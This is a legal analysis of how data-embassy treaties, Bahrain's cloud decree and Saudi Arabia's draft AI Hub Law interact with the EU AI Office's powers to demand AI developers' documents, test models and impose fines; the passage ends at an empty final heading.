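Most records exist in several copies, and the protection of one does not always extend to the rest. The best authority on this is the UK Supreme Court's decision in *R (on the application of Bancoult No 3) v Secretary of State* (2018). The claimant chaired a group representing the Chagos Islanders, whom Britain had removed from their homes in the Indian Ocean between 1971 and 1973. He challenged a marine reserve that Britain set up around the islands in 2010, alleging that its real purpose was to stop the islanders from returning. His main evidence was a cable that the American embassy in London had sent to Washington in May 2009 after a meeting with British officials. WikiLeaks obtained the cable and newspapers printed it. The British government objected that Article 24 of the Vienna Convention barred the courts from using it.

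All seven judges held that the trial court should have admitted the cable. The embassy in London had sent it to the State Department, to military commands and to the embassy in Mauritius, and each recipient's copy belonged to the recipient's own files. Nobody could show that the leaked copy came from the embassy in London. Under Lord Sumption's test, a document is part of a mission's archive if the mission's staff control it, regardless of who wrote it or what it is about. One copy of a document can therefore be inviolable when another copy is not. The judges also held that the cable had lost any protection once anyone could read it in a newspaper.

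Under this reasoning, if a developer persuades a state to store a safety report in a data embassy, the copies that the developer's board and auditors already have stay unprotected. But according to the UK Supreme Court's summary of the case, Lady Hale thought a mission could keep control of a document after sending it out, for instance by marking it as confidential or restricting its further use. If other judges agreed with her, a government could protect its own papers in this way when its contractors hold them.

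Another part of the ruling favours the owner of the archive. The Supreme Court held that a court, as an organ of the host state, normally may not use papers that someone has taken from a mission's archive without permission, unless they are already public. It rejected the view of the lawyer F. A. Mann, which the Court of Appeal had followed, that inviolability meant only freedom from official interference, so that a court could freely use a document if the host state had played no part in removing it. If a technician copied confidential Estonian files from the Luxembourg room and sent them to a regulator, a Luxembourg judge might well refuse to look at them, assuming that "inviolable" means the same in the Estonian treaty as in the convention. That seems likely, since the drafters borrowed the word from the convention.

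The judges left more doubt about courts in other countries. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Chagossians* (2014), the islanders had argued on appeal that the convention did not apply at all, because the cable had not come from the embassy in London and Britain was therefore not the "receiving state". Lord Sumption wrote that Article 24 describes a status that holds against everyone, but he placed the duty to give effect to it on the receiving state. Nearly every country has joined the Vienna Convention, so a claim to universal respect for embassy archives is at least arguable. Lord Sumption's remark gives a data embassy some support at best, because only two states have joined the Estonian agreement.

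### When the state is running a business

The treaties are designed for a government storing its own official records. But some governments also own companies that develop AI, such as Humain, which Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched in 2025. Such a company might claim that it is part of the state and that foreign courts and regulators have no power over it.

State immunity once protected foreign governments from almost all lawsuits. Most countries now make an exception for commercial activity, on the view that a government engaged in trade should be as answerable in court as a private trader. Under the American statute, the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976, judges look at the nature of the activity and disregard its purpose. The US Supreme Court applied this test to Argentina in 1992. Argentina had issued bonds to help stabilise its currency, which is a governmental purpose,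 but the activity was commercial because private companies issue bonds too. Selling access to a language model is commercial by the same test, even if the government behind it wants national prestige more than profit. Britain's State Immunity Act of 1978 leads to a similar result, because it gives a separate state-owned company immunity only for things it does in the exercise of sovereign authority.

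Many state-owned companies may not qualify for immunity in the first place, so a court would not need to consider whether the exception for trading applies. Under the American statute, a company normally counts as part of a foreign state only if it is an organ of that state or the state directly owns most of its shares. A developer that a wealth fund owns through several layers of companies could fail that test.

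Seizing a state's property is harder than suing the state. Courts generally allow it only if the state uses the property for commercial purposes, and mixed use can defeat the claim. In 1984 Britain's highest court refused to let a creditor take money from the Colombian embassy's bank account, although the embassy paid some ordinary suppliers from it. A government could make the same argument about servers that process both tax returns and questions from paying customers. That would help it keep the machines, but it would not excuse the company from answering a regulator's letter.

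A data embassy treaty can give more protection than general law does. Neither Article 5 of the Estonian agreement nor its counterpart in Monaco's has an exception for commercial activity. If Estonia started selling AI services from its room in Luxembourg, a Luxembourg court could not seize the servers to pay a customer's claim, and Luxembourg's remedy would be to complain about incompatible use under Article 7. Saudi Arabia's draft law would also grant immunities to some of its hubs. But these protections bind only the host state's courts. A judge in New York would apply American law, under which courts have held a state-owned company in contempt for ignoring a subpoena.

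The EU is no more likely to be deterred by a claim of immunity. The AI Act's definition of a provider includes public authorities, and the Commission has long applied competition law to state-owned and private firms alike. When it investigated Gazprom, the gas company that the Russian state controls, President Putin signed a decree in September 2012 that required strategic companies to get official permission before giving information to foreign regulators. Such a decree works as a blocking statute, and it is a more serious obstacle than a claim of immunity because it puts the people who would hand over the files at risk. The Commission continued its investigation anyway. Gazprom still had gas to sell in Europe, and in 2018 it accepted binding commitments to end the case.

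## Bahrain's cloud law and Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law

Luxembourg agreed not to interfere with Estonia's and Monaco's own data. A 2018 Bahraini statute goes further by letting foreign law govern what private companies store in Bahraini data centres. Saudi Arabia published a more ambitious draft in April 2025. Both texts give authorities in a customer's home state a direct way to obtain records. A regulator from any other state would get almost no help from either text, though it could still send its order to the company.

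### Whose data the Bahraini decree covers

King Hamad issued *Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018* on 28 November 2018 to encourage foreigners to use and invest in cloud services in Bahrain. It has only six sections. Bahrain's Ministry of Legal Affairs publishes an English translation next to the Arabic, but only the Arabic is official, and the two differ on a point that matters to regulators.

The decree covers a customer only if it is a "Foreign Party", an entity that exists under the law of a foreign state. Foreign governments and private companies qualify, but Bahraini firms do not, and individuals seem not to either. The customer must also have a contract with a company that sells cloud computing to the public, and Bahrain's cabinet must have designated both the data centre and the customer's home state. Designating one of a provider's data centres covers all its others in Bahrain. According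 to *Digital Embassies Get a Global Rulebook in WEF and Bain White Paper*, ComplexDiscovery's account of a World Economic Forum paper, Switzerland is one of the states whose law can apply.

The condition about public cloud services excludes some AI companies. A developer that rents chips from a cloud provider can come under the decree, but one that runs its own servers in Manama for its own use is not a cloud customer, so ordinary Bahraini law applies to whatever it keeps there.

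For such a developer, the decree covers "Customer Content", which means the software, data, text, audio, video and images that the customer or its users transfer to the provider, plus any "computational results" they derive from the service. A safety report in a storage account is clearly data. Weights that a company trains on rented chips, and transcripts of tests it runs there, appear to be computational results. This wording fits AI better than the American statute of 1986 does.

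The definition does not cover the provider's own business records, such as an invoice for rented chips, because the customer neither transferred nor computed them. Bahraini authorities keep their ordinary powers over these records, and a regulator could learn a good deal from such an invoice about how large a model the customer trained.

### Which foreign orders take effect in Bahrain

Section 3 subjects customer content to the laws of the state where the customer is "domiciled, constituted or established", and to the "exclusive jurisdiction" of that state's courts and public authorities. The decree defines jurisdiction as the power to issue binding orders to the provider or the customer, including orders to give access to content, disclose it or preserve it. It does not limit these orders to criminal cases.

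Suppose a Swiss company stores its test records with a designated cloud provider in Manama. If Swiss law lets a Swiss regulator demand those records, the regulator can write directly to the provider, and Bahraini law treats the order as binding. The provider must inform Bahrain's Attorney General in writing "as soon as practicable" and enclose a copy, but the decree does not make it wait for permission. (The Arabic text names the Public Prosecution, which the Attorney General heads.) If the regulator writes to the customer instead, nobody has to tell the Attorney General.

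If a provider refuses, the Swiss regulator can ask Bahrain for help. The competent judge and the Attorney General must then order enforcement, using their powers under a 2014 law on information technology crimes. The decree gives them no grounds for rejecting the request, which is a stronger commitment than most governments make to foreign regulators.

Bahrain enforces only final orders, meaning those that can no longer be appealed. This is inconvenient for a regulator seeking disclosure of a document, but a more serious problem for one trying to preserve it, because a preservation order is most useful in the first few days, before anyone has deleted anything. A determined company can keep an appeal going for years, and during that time the order formally binds the provider but no Bahraini official has to enforce it.

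The Arabic text, unlike the translation, also limits enforcement to orders that the foreign authority issued to the service provider. A regulator that had ordered only the customer to produce its records would apparently need a new order. It would be safer to address the original order to both the customer and the provider.

Unlike the Luxembourg treaties, the decree has no rule against entry, and it gives no immunity to the building, the machines or the staff. Bahraini police arguably have no power over the content, because another state has exclusive jurisdiction over it, but they can still enter the building for other reasons. It is unclear what would happen to a customer's files if one of the cloud provider's creditors had the servers seized. The decree has no national security exception. If Bahrain falls out with a foreign state, the cabinet can remove that state from the list, but the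 decree continues to apply to that state for 120 days after its removal.

### Saudi Arabia's three hubs

CST (2025), the Saudi communications regulator, opened a consultation on the draft Global AI Hub Law on 14 April 2025 and closed it a month later. The draft mentions artificial intelligence only in its title and otherwise refers to "advanced technologies", as O'Connell (2025) notes in *KSA*. The law firm Pinsent Masons quoted the ten-page text at some length in *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law*, and Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025) summarises it article by article. The draft provides for three kinds of hub, each of which can be a whole data centre or a clearly separated part of one.

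| | Private Hub | Extended Hub | Virtual Hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | A foreign government, for its own data and services | A private operator, for itself or its subscribers | Customers of a Saudi cloud provider |
| Legal basis | An agreement between the two governments | An agreement between the two governments and another with the operator | Approval by a Saudi authority |
| Governing law | The guest state's | The guest state's | That of the state where the customer is domiciled or incorporated |
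| Immunities | For staff, premises, communications, data and technology, within limits set by the agreement | Apparently as for Private Hubs, unless the parties agree otherwise | None listed |
| Saudi powers while the hub operates | Entry in an emergency | As for Private Hubs, unless the parties agree otherwise | Action against content that could harm Saudi Arabia or another state |
| Protection after termination | For the period in the agreement | For the period in the agreement | For 120 days |

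The Private Hub is the closest to Estonia's arrangement in Luxembourg, but it differs mainly by adding immunity for staff, which Luxembourg did not grant. A systems administrator in a Private Hub might be able to ignore a Saudi summons if the agreement between the two governments allowed it. O'Connell reported that Saudi officials could enter for a fire or a national emergency. "National emergency" is a much looser term than "fire", so a guest state would want the agreement to define it.

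Lawyers have read the Extended Hub in different ways. O'Connell described it as a place where an approved company looks after a guest state's data. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) says the operator hosts "for itself or for its own subscribers' use". This reading fits better with the consultation notice, in which CST said the Extended and Virtual models were meant for large AI and cloud companies. It would mean that an AI developer could run its own hub, but the developer's home government would first have to sign an agreement with Saudi Arabia and guarantee that the developer would obey the relevant laws and follow international practice on data protection and cybersecurity. A government might well hesitate to give that guarantee for a private company.

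The Extended Hub is the only one of the three hub types in which a private company might obtain immunity, but the draft is vague about it. According to Al Tamimi & Company, the provisions for Private Hubs would apply to it unless the parties agreed otherwise. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) calls the wording "not crystal clear", and Middle East Briefing's *Saudi Arabia Invites Global Feedback on Draft Global AI Hub Law* lists the privileges as "Limited". Even on the reading most generous to the operator, it would normally remain subject to Saudi law for anything it did outside the hub, so Saudi police could search its sales office in Riyadh, for example, and read any copies of the hub's data they found there.

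A Virtual Hub needs no agreement between governments. A provider incorporated in Saudi Arabia would get approval from a new "Competent Authority" and then host each customer's content under the law of the customer's home state, much as in Bahrain. This version would probably interest most AI companies, because they could sign up without involving their own governments. Local opposition gives American developers a reason to look abroad. The Arab Gulf States Institute's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed AI data centres in their area, and describes how Saudi Arabia and the Emirates are competing for the computing that moves overseas.

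### "Exclusive jurisdiction" in a Virtual Hub

Pinsent Masons quotes the draft as placing content in a Virtual Hub under the "exclusive jurisdiction, responsibility and liability" of the designated foreign state's courts and public authorities. They could order that the content be produced, disclosed or preserved. According to O'Connell, Saudi authorities would help enforce orders that were final and executable, so the problem with urgent preservation orders would arise here too.

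The Saudi draft's phrase "responsibility and liability" does not appear in Bahrain's decree, and it suggests that Saudi Arabia wants someone else to be responsible for what customers store. According to Al Tamimi & Company's summary, the designated state's authorities "shall exercise appropriate oversight, investigation and enforcement powers" over the content. A Saudi statute can't impose that duty on a foreign regulator, and since a Virtual Hub requires no agreement with the foreign state, its regulator may not even know about the arrangement. Yeong warned about this gap in commercial data embassies.

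A state can be designated only if the customer is domiciled or incorporated there, regardless of where the model's users live. A corporate group can choose which of its companies signs the contract, so a developer based in Paris could sign through a subsidiary in a country that has no AI regulator. If Saudi Arabia approved that country, the content would be beyond the reach of French authorities under Saudi law. The Competent Authority would review every Virtual Hub and the states designated for it, so it could reject such an arrangement, though it would have little reason to.

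Saudi authorities would also keep the power to "take action" if they reasonably considered that hosting or processing the content could be "a harmful act against the Kingdom or any other state", or interference in another state's internal affairs. The reference to other states is broad enough that if criminals used a model in a Virtual Hub to attack Spanish hospitals, Spain could ask Saudi Arabia to intervene even if the customer was American. But Saudi Arabia would decide whether to do so, and a developer's failure to submit safety paperwork is unlikely to count as harm to a state.

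This power may threaten developers more than it helps regulators. Officials who suspect that content is harmful will presumably want to inspect it, and the content could include a company's model weights. Under another clause, nothing in the law should prejudice Saudi Arabia's safety, national security, diplomatic relations or sovereignty. Together, the two provisions would cover nearly any case that the Saudi government cared about.

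### When a hub closes

Saudi Arabia's Council of Ministers, or its delegate, could end any hub agreement or approval to protect the country's safety, national security or sovereignty, or after breaking off diplomatic relations with the foreign state. For a Virtual Hub, the law would then continue to apply for 120 days so that customers could move their data. Pinsent Masons reported that the termination notice could allow longer, while Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* treats 120 days as the maximum. For Private and Extended Hubs, the agreement between the governments would set the period.

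Estonia has 24 months in Luxembourg, and its archives stay protected even after that. Four months is still enough time to copy files, including weights, although a company running a large model might struggle to find enough chips elsewhere by then. The period is a bigger problem for a regulator in the designated state, because Saudi authorities would help only with final orders, and a contested order will rarely become final that quickly. By the end of the four months, a sensible customer would have moved everything out, quite possibly to a country with no such duty to help.

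### What is left for a regulator from another state

A Bahraini or Saudi statute that makes a foreign state's jurisdiction "exclusive" determines only which state's orders local officials will respect. If an American developer keeps its test records in a Virtual Hub and the United States is the designated state, the EU's AI Office could still order the developer itself to produce them. The Bahraini decree contains no penalty for disclosing content to anyone, so it is not a blocking statute on its face. Neither Pinsent Masons nor Al Tamimi & Company described such a penalty in the Saudi draft.

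The AI Office would have more trouble if the developer refused and the Office turned to the cloud provider. The provider could reply that, under local law, only American authorities may give orders about this content. If the provider complied anyway, perhaps to protect its business in Europe, the customer could sue it for breach of contract, and the provider would have no order recognised by local law to cite in its defence.

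Asking the host state would probably fail as well. Bahrain must enforce orders from the customer's home state, but anyone else would be asking Bahraini officials to disregard their own statute. Section 5 of the decree keeps in force any "additional protection or privileges" under other laws and treaties, which helps customers more than foreign regulators. The AI Office could instead ask an American agency to issue the order, but the agency would need both the power and the will to do so, and the request would add another government to an already slow process.

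O'Connell reported that the Competent Authority would keep a register of all hubs, listing the foreign state and agreements for each. If foreign regulators could consult it, they would know which government had authority over a company's content before contacting anyone.

### Is the European Commission an authority of a member state?

Suppose the customer is a French company and France is the designated state. Bahrain's decree and the Saudi draft both refer to the authorities of a state, but the AI Office is part of the European Commission, which is an EU body. Read literally, both texts would cover an order from a French court but not one from the Commission.

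There is, however, a reasonable argument that the Commission is the competent public authority for France. Both texts apply the law of the customer's home state, and EU regulations are part of the law in France. France and the other member states have also given the Commission a task that each might otherwise have done itself. Nils Rauer, a Frankfurt lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons, expected the hubs to allow the AI Act to apply "without any complex implementation procedure". Al Tamimi & Company described Virtual Hubs as operating under agreements that grant data sovereignty to designated foreign states "or other relevant authorities", which might leave room for an EU body.

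The argument is convincing about which law applies but weaker about whose orders a Gulf judge must enforce. The AI Act could govern a French company's records in Riyadh without giving the Commission any standing before a Saudi court. The Bahraini decree's definition of a foreign state includes "territorial units" that have their own laws, which would presumably cover an American state or a Swiss canton, but it does not mention unions of states such as the EU. A cautious judge could take that omission as a reason to turn the Commission away.

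Even inside the EU, the Commission cannot collect an unpaid fine until a national authority has attached an enforcement order to the decision imposing it. The Commission could similarly ask a French court or agency to make its own demand for the records, if French law allowed this. It would be more reliable to give the Commission authority in advance. A member state negotiating an agreement for an Extended Hub could have the Commission named as one of its competent authorities, and Saudi Arabia could add a similar definition to the rules for Virtual Hubs.

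### Is the Saudi law in force?

CMS reported in May 2026 that Saudi Arabia had not enacted the draft Global AI Hub Law. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia’s New Digital Economy*, published in late July 2026, lists many new Saudi policies and consultations on AI and data, but not the Hub Law.

In August, however, the Saudi communications ministry presented the draft Global AI Hub Law to investors as an existing law. The ministry's catalogue, *KSA's National Service Catalogue for AI Data Centers* (2026), offers all three types of hub under the "new Global AI Hub Law". It describes Extended Hubs as a way for governments and private operators to run AI with "full sovereignty and diplomatic immunity" through agreements between governments.

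The catalogue is poor evidence that the government adopted the law over the summer, although it may have done so. It cites no royal decree, date or official gazette, which a ministry hoping to reassure investors would have every reason to include. The catalogue is a sales document that also offers land, electricity prices fixed for 15 years and duty-free chip imports, and it seems to be advertising a law that the ministry expects to have. Unless a decree has brought the law into force, a company that rents servers in Riyadh has only its contract with its cloud provider and whatever protection ordinary Saudi law gives it.

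The promise of diplomatic immunity for private operators also goes beyond the draft. Pinsent Masons quoted the phrase "appropriate immunities and privileges" from the provisions on Private Hubs, under which the agreement between governments would set the limits of that protection. Running a data centre does not give a company diplomatic status, so an operator's immunity would have to come from an agreement that its own government had signed, and the ministry's catalogue names no government that has signed one. Private and Extended Hubs cannot open without such agreements, even if the law is in force. Virtual Hubs could open sooner, because they need only the law and the Competent Authority's approval.

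### Digital embassies in the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates has so far announced only intentions. In January 2026 G42 launched its "Digital Embassies" framework, which has the support of an Emirati assistant foreign minister and includes software meant to apply each state's rules to its data. G42 named no government that had signed the agreement the framework requires. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement* says that in the same month the Emirates and India told officials to "explore the possibility" of digital embassies "under mutually recognised sovereignty arrangements". India's own summary, PMIndia's *List of Outcomes*, also records only an agreement to explore the idea. NewKerala's *India, UAE to explore possibility of establishing 'Digital Embassies'* (2026) reported that India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, said the idea would involve setting up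 a regulatory framework and that few countries had tried it. The two governments have yet to settle whose orders would apply in such an embassy, or whether Emirati or Indian police could enter it.

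## The EU AI Office's powers over documents and models

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had the power to demand documents from any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, and to demand access to the model itself. It can send these demands without a Gulf government's help. The AI Act makes no exception for documents or models held abroad, and a company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. However, the Office relies on the company to provide the documents and access. These provisions give EU officials no power to enter a data centre, and the inspection powers that the EU added in July 2026 allow entry only to premises inside the Union.

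The Act applies to every provider that places a model on the EU market, including those based outside the EU, as the marked-up copy of the law in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Some articles give powers to "the Commission" and others to "the AI Office", but both names mean the same body under the definitions reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*.

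### From talks to a formal request

Most cases should begin with talks. In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office calls "technical compliance dialogues" its "first tool of choice" and adds that it may use its formal powers where talks are not sufficient. The Act also allows the AI Office to hold a "structured dialogue" before it requests documents, access or changes to a model. A company cannot insist on one and cannot be fined merely for declining to take part.

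According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, that article lets the AI Office formally request the documentation that the Act requires a provider to draw up, and "any additional information" it needs to assess whether the provider is complying. Providers must document how they trained and tested their models, except for some that release them as open source. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as having "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

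The phrase "additional information" covers raw test transcripts, logs and internal emails. No rule requires a company to create these records, but they may show whether its official account is true. A company could object that a particular file is not necessary for checking its compliance, which would be a stronger objection than that the file is stored in Riyadh.

A request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of the fines for misleading answers. The provider "or its representative" must supply the information. Lawyers may send the reply, but the client remains responsible for errors or omissions.

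*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedural details. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. A provider can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline expires. It must normally submit documents digitally, and the Commission treats an unusable document as never received. So a company that copied an encrypted file out of a data zone and sent it without the key would not have answered the request.

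### Two grounds for testing a model

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board, a body of member states' representatives. The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds for an evaluation. The Office can check whether the provider complies with the Act if the information gathered under Article 91 is "insufficient". It can also investigate risks that a model with systemic risk poses at EU level, particularly after a warning from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Office.

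The compliance ground makes withholding records a poor strategy. Suppose a developer replies that its test results are in a protected building in Riyadh and sends only a short summary. The AI Office then has insufficient information, which allows it to demand the model, and the model is much more valuable than the test results.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the AI Office's powers as escalating in sequence. That is broadly right, but the AI Office does not have to request documents before testing a model on the systemic-risk ground, so it could go straight to testing the most capable models.

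The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. It must consider their ties to AI companies, including any contracts with the provider over at least the previous 12 months. The experts must keep business secrets confidential and follow security protocols. A provider can object to an expert in writing but cannot veto the appointment.

These rules became somewhat stricter after the Commission published a draft in March 2026. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) complained on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, that the draft did not require experts to declare conflicts of interest. The final regulation requires a declaration from each expert and lets the Commission dismiss experts whose independence comes into serious doubt. Uuk also wanted experts to be banned from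 joining an AI company for 12 months afterwards, but the final regulation does not include this ban.

### What the AI Office can ask to see

The AI Act itself mentions access through APIs (the connections that let one program send questions to another), "further appropriate technical means and tools", and source code. Article 2 of the implementing regulation is much more specific. The Commission must adopt a decision that sets out the access it wants and the deadline, and the access may include:

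- a connection through an API
- internal access
- the source code
- the model's weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while it runs.

The Commission can also ask for every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. If engineers in California work every day on a model in a Riyadh data zone, the company can hardly claim that there is no connection the AI Office could use. It might still argue that Saudi law allows access by its employees but not by foreign officials.

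The AI Office is not automatically entitled to everything on the list. Access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", so the Office would have to justify demanding weights if it could answer its questions through an ordinary connection. Such a dispute would depend largely on the technical question of what testers can learn at each level of access.

Once the Commission has adopted its decision, the provider must ensure that no "technical or other constraints" materially impede the evaluation. The decision can set a minimum connection speed and capacity, which prevents a company from providing a link that is too slow to use. The word "other" is broad enough to cover a hosting contract that bars outsiders from the servers. It is less clear whether the word covers a host state's law, but the regulation has no exception for foreign law and puts the duty on the provider, which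 chose the host.

The Commission can require the provider to switch off any logging that would record the tests. Otherwise the provider could read the questions and adjust the model to pass. This is harder to guarantee in a data zone, because the cloud company that runs the servers may keep its own logs, and the regulation places this duty only on the provider.

It is also unclear whether "access to model weights" means receiving a copy in Brussels or examining the file where it is stored. The provider could invite evaluators into the building to access hosting infrastructure, but EU officials would still need the host state's consent to work there, which Bahrain and Saudi Arabia have not promised.

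The draft already contained most of this list. CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) noted that the draft covered weights and hosting infrastructure, and Uuk welcomed the detail because it reduced the risk of long court battles over access. He also asked for an explicit right to test versions of a model without its safeguards, and for evaluation periods long enough for the model's complexity. The final regulation includes neither. However, the Commission could probably reach the versions without safeguards by demanding the same access that employees have, and it can set a long evaluation period in its decision.

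### Location and entry

Articles 91 and 92 do not mention where a provider keeps its records or its model. A company might argue that the articles therefore cover only records and models inside the EU. Microsoft successfully made a similar argument about emails stored in Dublin, until Congress changed the law. The argument is weaker here because the AI Act expressly covers providers in other countries. Most of these providers keep their records at home, so a power to see only the records they kept in Europe would be nearly useless.

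A company could more plausibly say that the records belong to someone else, such as a separate subsidiary in the Gulf. Article 91 has no equivalent of the American "possession, custody or control" test to settle how hard a provider must try to get them. But the provider itself has a duty to draw up the technical documentation. If it has none to send because a subsidiary holds the only copy, it may have broken that duty as well as the duty to answer.

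Neither article contains a power to enter or search premises or to seize anything. They also lack an express power to order a company to preserve records, which is a serious gap if the company can delete or move files while it discusses the scope of a request.

### Inspections under the July 2026 amendments

The AI Office gained a power of entry in July 2026, but it covers AI systems, not models as such. A system is a product built on a trained model, such as a chatbot with its app. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), rewrote part of Article 75 and added Articles 75a to 75d. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

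The AI Office now has sole responsibility for AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. A developer's own chatbot would normally come under this rule. The Office also supervises AI systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate.

| | Models (Articles 91–93 and 101) | AI systems (Articles 75–75c) |
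|---|---|---|
| Requests for information | The provider must answer | The company must answer a decision, but not a "simple request" |
| Access to the technology | Yes, possibly including weights | Yes, with explanations from the company |
| Orders to preserve records | No express power | Yes |
| Entry to premises | No express power | Business premises in the EU |
| Daily penalties | Mentioned, but with no rate or procedure | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |

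During an inspection, officials can enter the company's premises "located in the Union", examine and copy data, question staff, and seal rooms and records. If the company resists, national authorities must help the officials and can call the police. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the AI Office must apply for it. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* compared an earlier version of these powers to those in competition law.

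Article 75a therefore allows an inspector to enter the developer's office in Dublin and ask an employee for files, but not to enter a data centre in Riyadh. It is less clear whether she can make the employee open a file on a Saudi server. The article covers data "irrespective of the medium on which they are stored", which seems to refer to paper and disks, not countries. It also permits "remote" inspections but doesn't explain what they involve. EU judges have considered a similar question in another field, in a case involving the Chinese scanner maker Nuctech.

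The AI Office might learn about a model while inspecting a system. It may use what it finds "only for the purpose of this Regulation", which means the whole AI Act, so it could apparently use a test report from a chatbot inspection as evidence about the model behind the chatbot. But the inspection has to serve the AI Office's tasks concerning systems, and a company could challenge one that was only a pretext for examining the model. The AI Office also has less to inspect for now, because the same amending law postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. That leaves mostly the bans on certain practices and the transparency rules.

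### The representative's copy

A developer from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the Union by written mandate before placing a model on the market there, under the rule reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. According to the summary in The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.54*, the representative must check that the developer has drawn up its technical documentation and keep a copy available to the AI Office and national authorities for ten years after the model goes on the market.

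Because of this rule, a developer that moves its documentation to the Gulf cannot keep the only copy there. Article 54 does not specify where the representative's copy must be stored, so a representative in Dublin could in theory use a server in Bahrain. But the representative would have to be able to open the file and hand it over, because the copy must be at the AI Office's disposal. The representative is subject to EU law regardless of what Bahrain has promised about the server.

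The AI Office can also address the representative "in addition to or instead of the provider", according to *Article 54 authorised representatives of providers of general purpose AI models*. So a developer in California cannot avoid a request by ignoring its mail. If the representative has reason to think that the developer is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why. The developer would then have to find a new representative.

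The representative's copy of the technical documentation includes an account of the tests and their results, but it need not include full transcripts, source code or weights. The AI Office still has to ask the developer for those. Representatives are unlikely to press the developer hard for missing files, since they are often service firms paid by the developer. Article 101 provides for fines on providers, not on their representatives.

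Developers of open-source models need no representative unless the model poses systemic risk. This exemption has little effect on access, because exempt developers have to publish their weights, which anyone can download.

### Changing a model or taking it off the market

Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, if the AI Office finds a problem, it can ask the provider to comply with the rules on documentation and representatives, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. The provider of a systemic-risk model can instead offer commitments, which the European Commission can make binding and then close the matter.

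The AI Office can request measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", so a developer could delay that request by blocking the evaluation. But Article 93 does not require an evaluation before the AI Office asks for proper documentation or for the model's withdrawal. A restriction on sales also requires nothing from inside the data zone, since the company can stop offering the model to customers in Paris while the weights stay in Riyadh.

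The article does not let the AI Office switch off an online service directly. The provider has to do it, and the penalty for refusing is a fine, which may not sway a company with few sales or assets in the EU.

Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation lets the Commission act faster by ordering interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings that could lead to a fine. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and evidence that at first sight shows an infringement. Missing records alone would rarely be urgent, but they might be if the model had just attacked a hospital's computers.

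Uuk asked the Commission to confirm that interim measures could apply to models already on sale, and to allow such measures after proceedings had begun. The final text does neither, so the Commission has to order interim measures before it opens proceedings, when it may have the least evidence. A provider might also challenge the Commission's power to order them. The AI Act authorised the Commission to write detailed rules for evaluations and safeguards for fine proceedings, and an order that blocks a model before any proceedings is hard to describe as either. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to request the same restriction. Its claim to model weights is less open to challenge, because weights fit easily within the Act's "appropriate technical means and tools".

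### What a refusal could cost

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion:

0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million.

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million, because 3% of that is €15 million. Below that turnover the fixed amount is the ceiling, so a start-up with a turnover of €40 million could be fined more than a third of a year's sales.

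The same maximum fine applies to ignoring a request for documents, giving a misleading answer, refusing access to a model and breaking the Act's other rules for these models. Article 101 sets no lower maximum for refused requests, although Christoph gives one of 1% or €7.5 million, figures that come from the Act's penalties concerning AI systems. A developer therefore faces the same maximum fine for hiding a damaging test report as for the violation the report reveals.

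To fine a provider, the Commission must show that it acted intentionally or negligently. A provider might argue that it could not retrieve its records because the host state's law forbade it. This argument could reduce the fine, since the Commission has to consider the gravity of the conduct and keep the penalty proportionate. It would be less convincing if the provider had moved the records there after the AI Office began asking questions.

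Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The draft had set the minimum at 14 days, according to CMS. Providers can challenge a fine at the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. Stalling gains them little because each new request for information restarts the five years the Commission normally has to impose a fine, up to a total of ten years plus any time in court.

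The weakest part of the system is the lack of a working daily penalty. If a model report is missing, the AI Office can threaten a large fine at the end of a long procedure, but it has no clear way to add a penalty for each day of refusal. Article 101 and the implementing regulation both refer to "periodic penalty payments", which grow until a company complies. Uuk pointed out that neither text gave the grounds, procedure or maximum, and asked the Commission to fill the gap, but it did not. For AI systems, the July amendments allow daily payments of up to 5%, which most naturally means 5% of an average day's turnover. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion a year, that would be about €2.7 million a day, and the total would pass €600 million after about seven months.

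### Requests since August 2026

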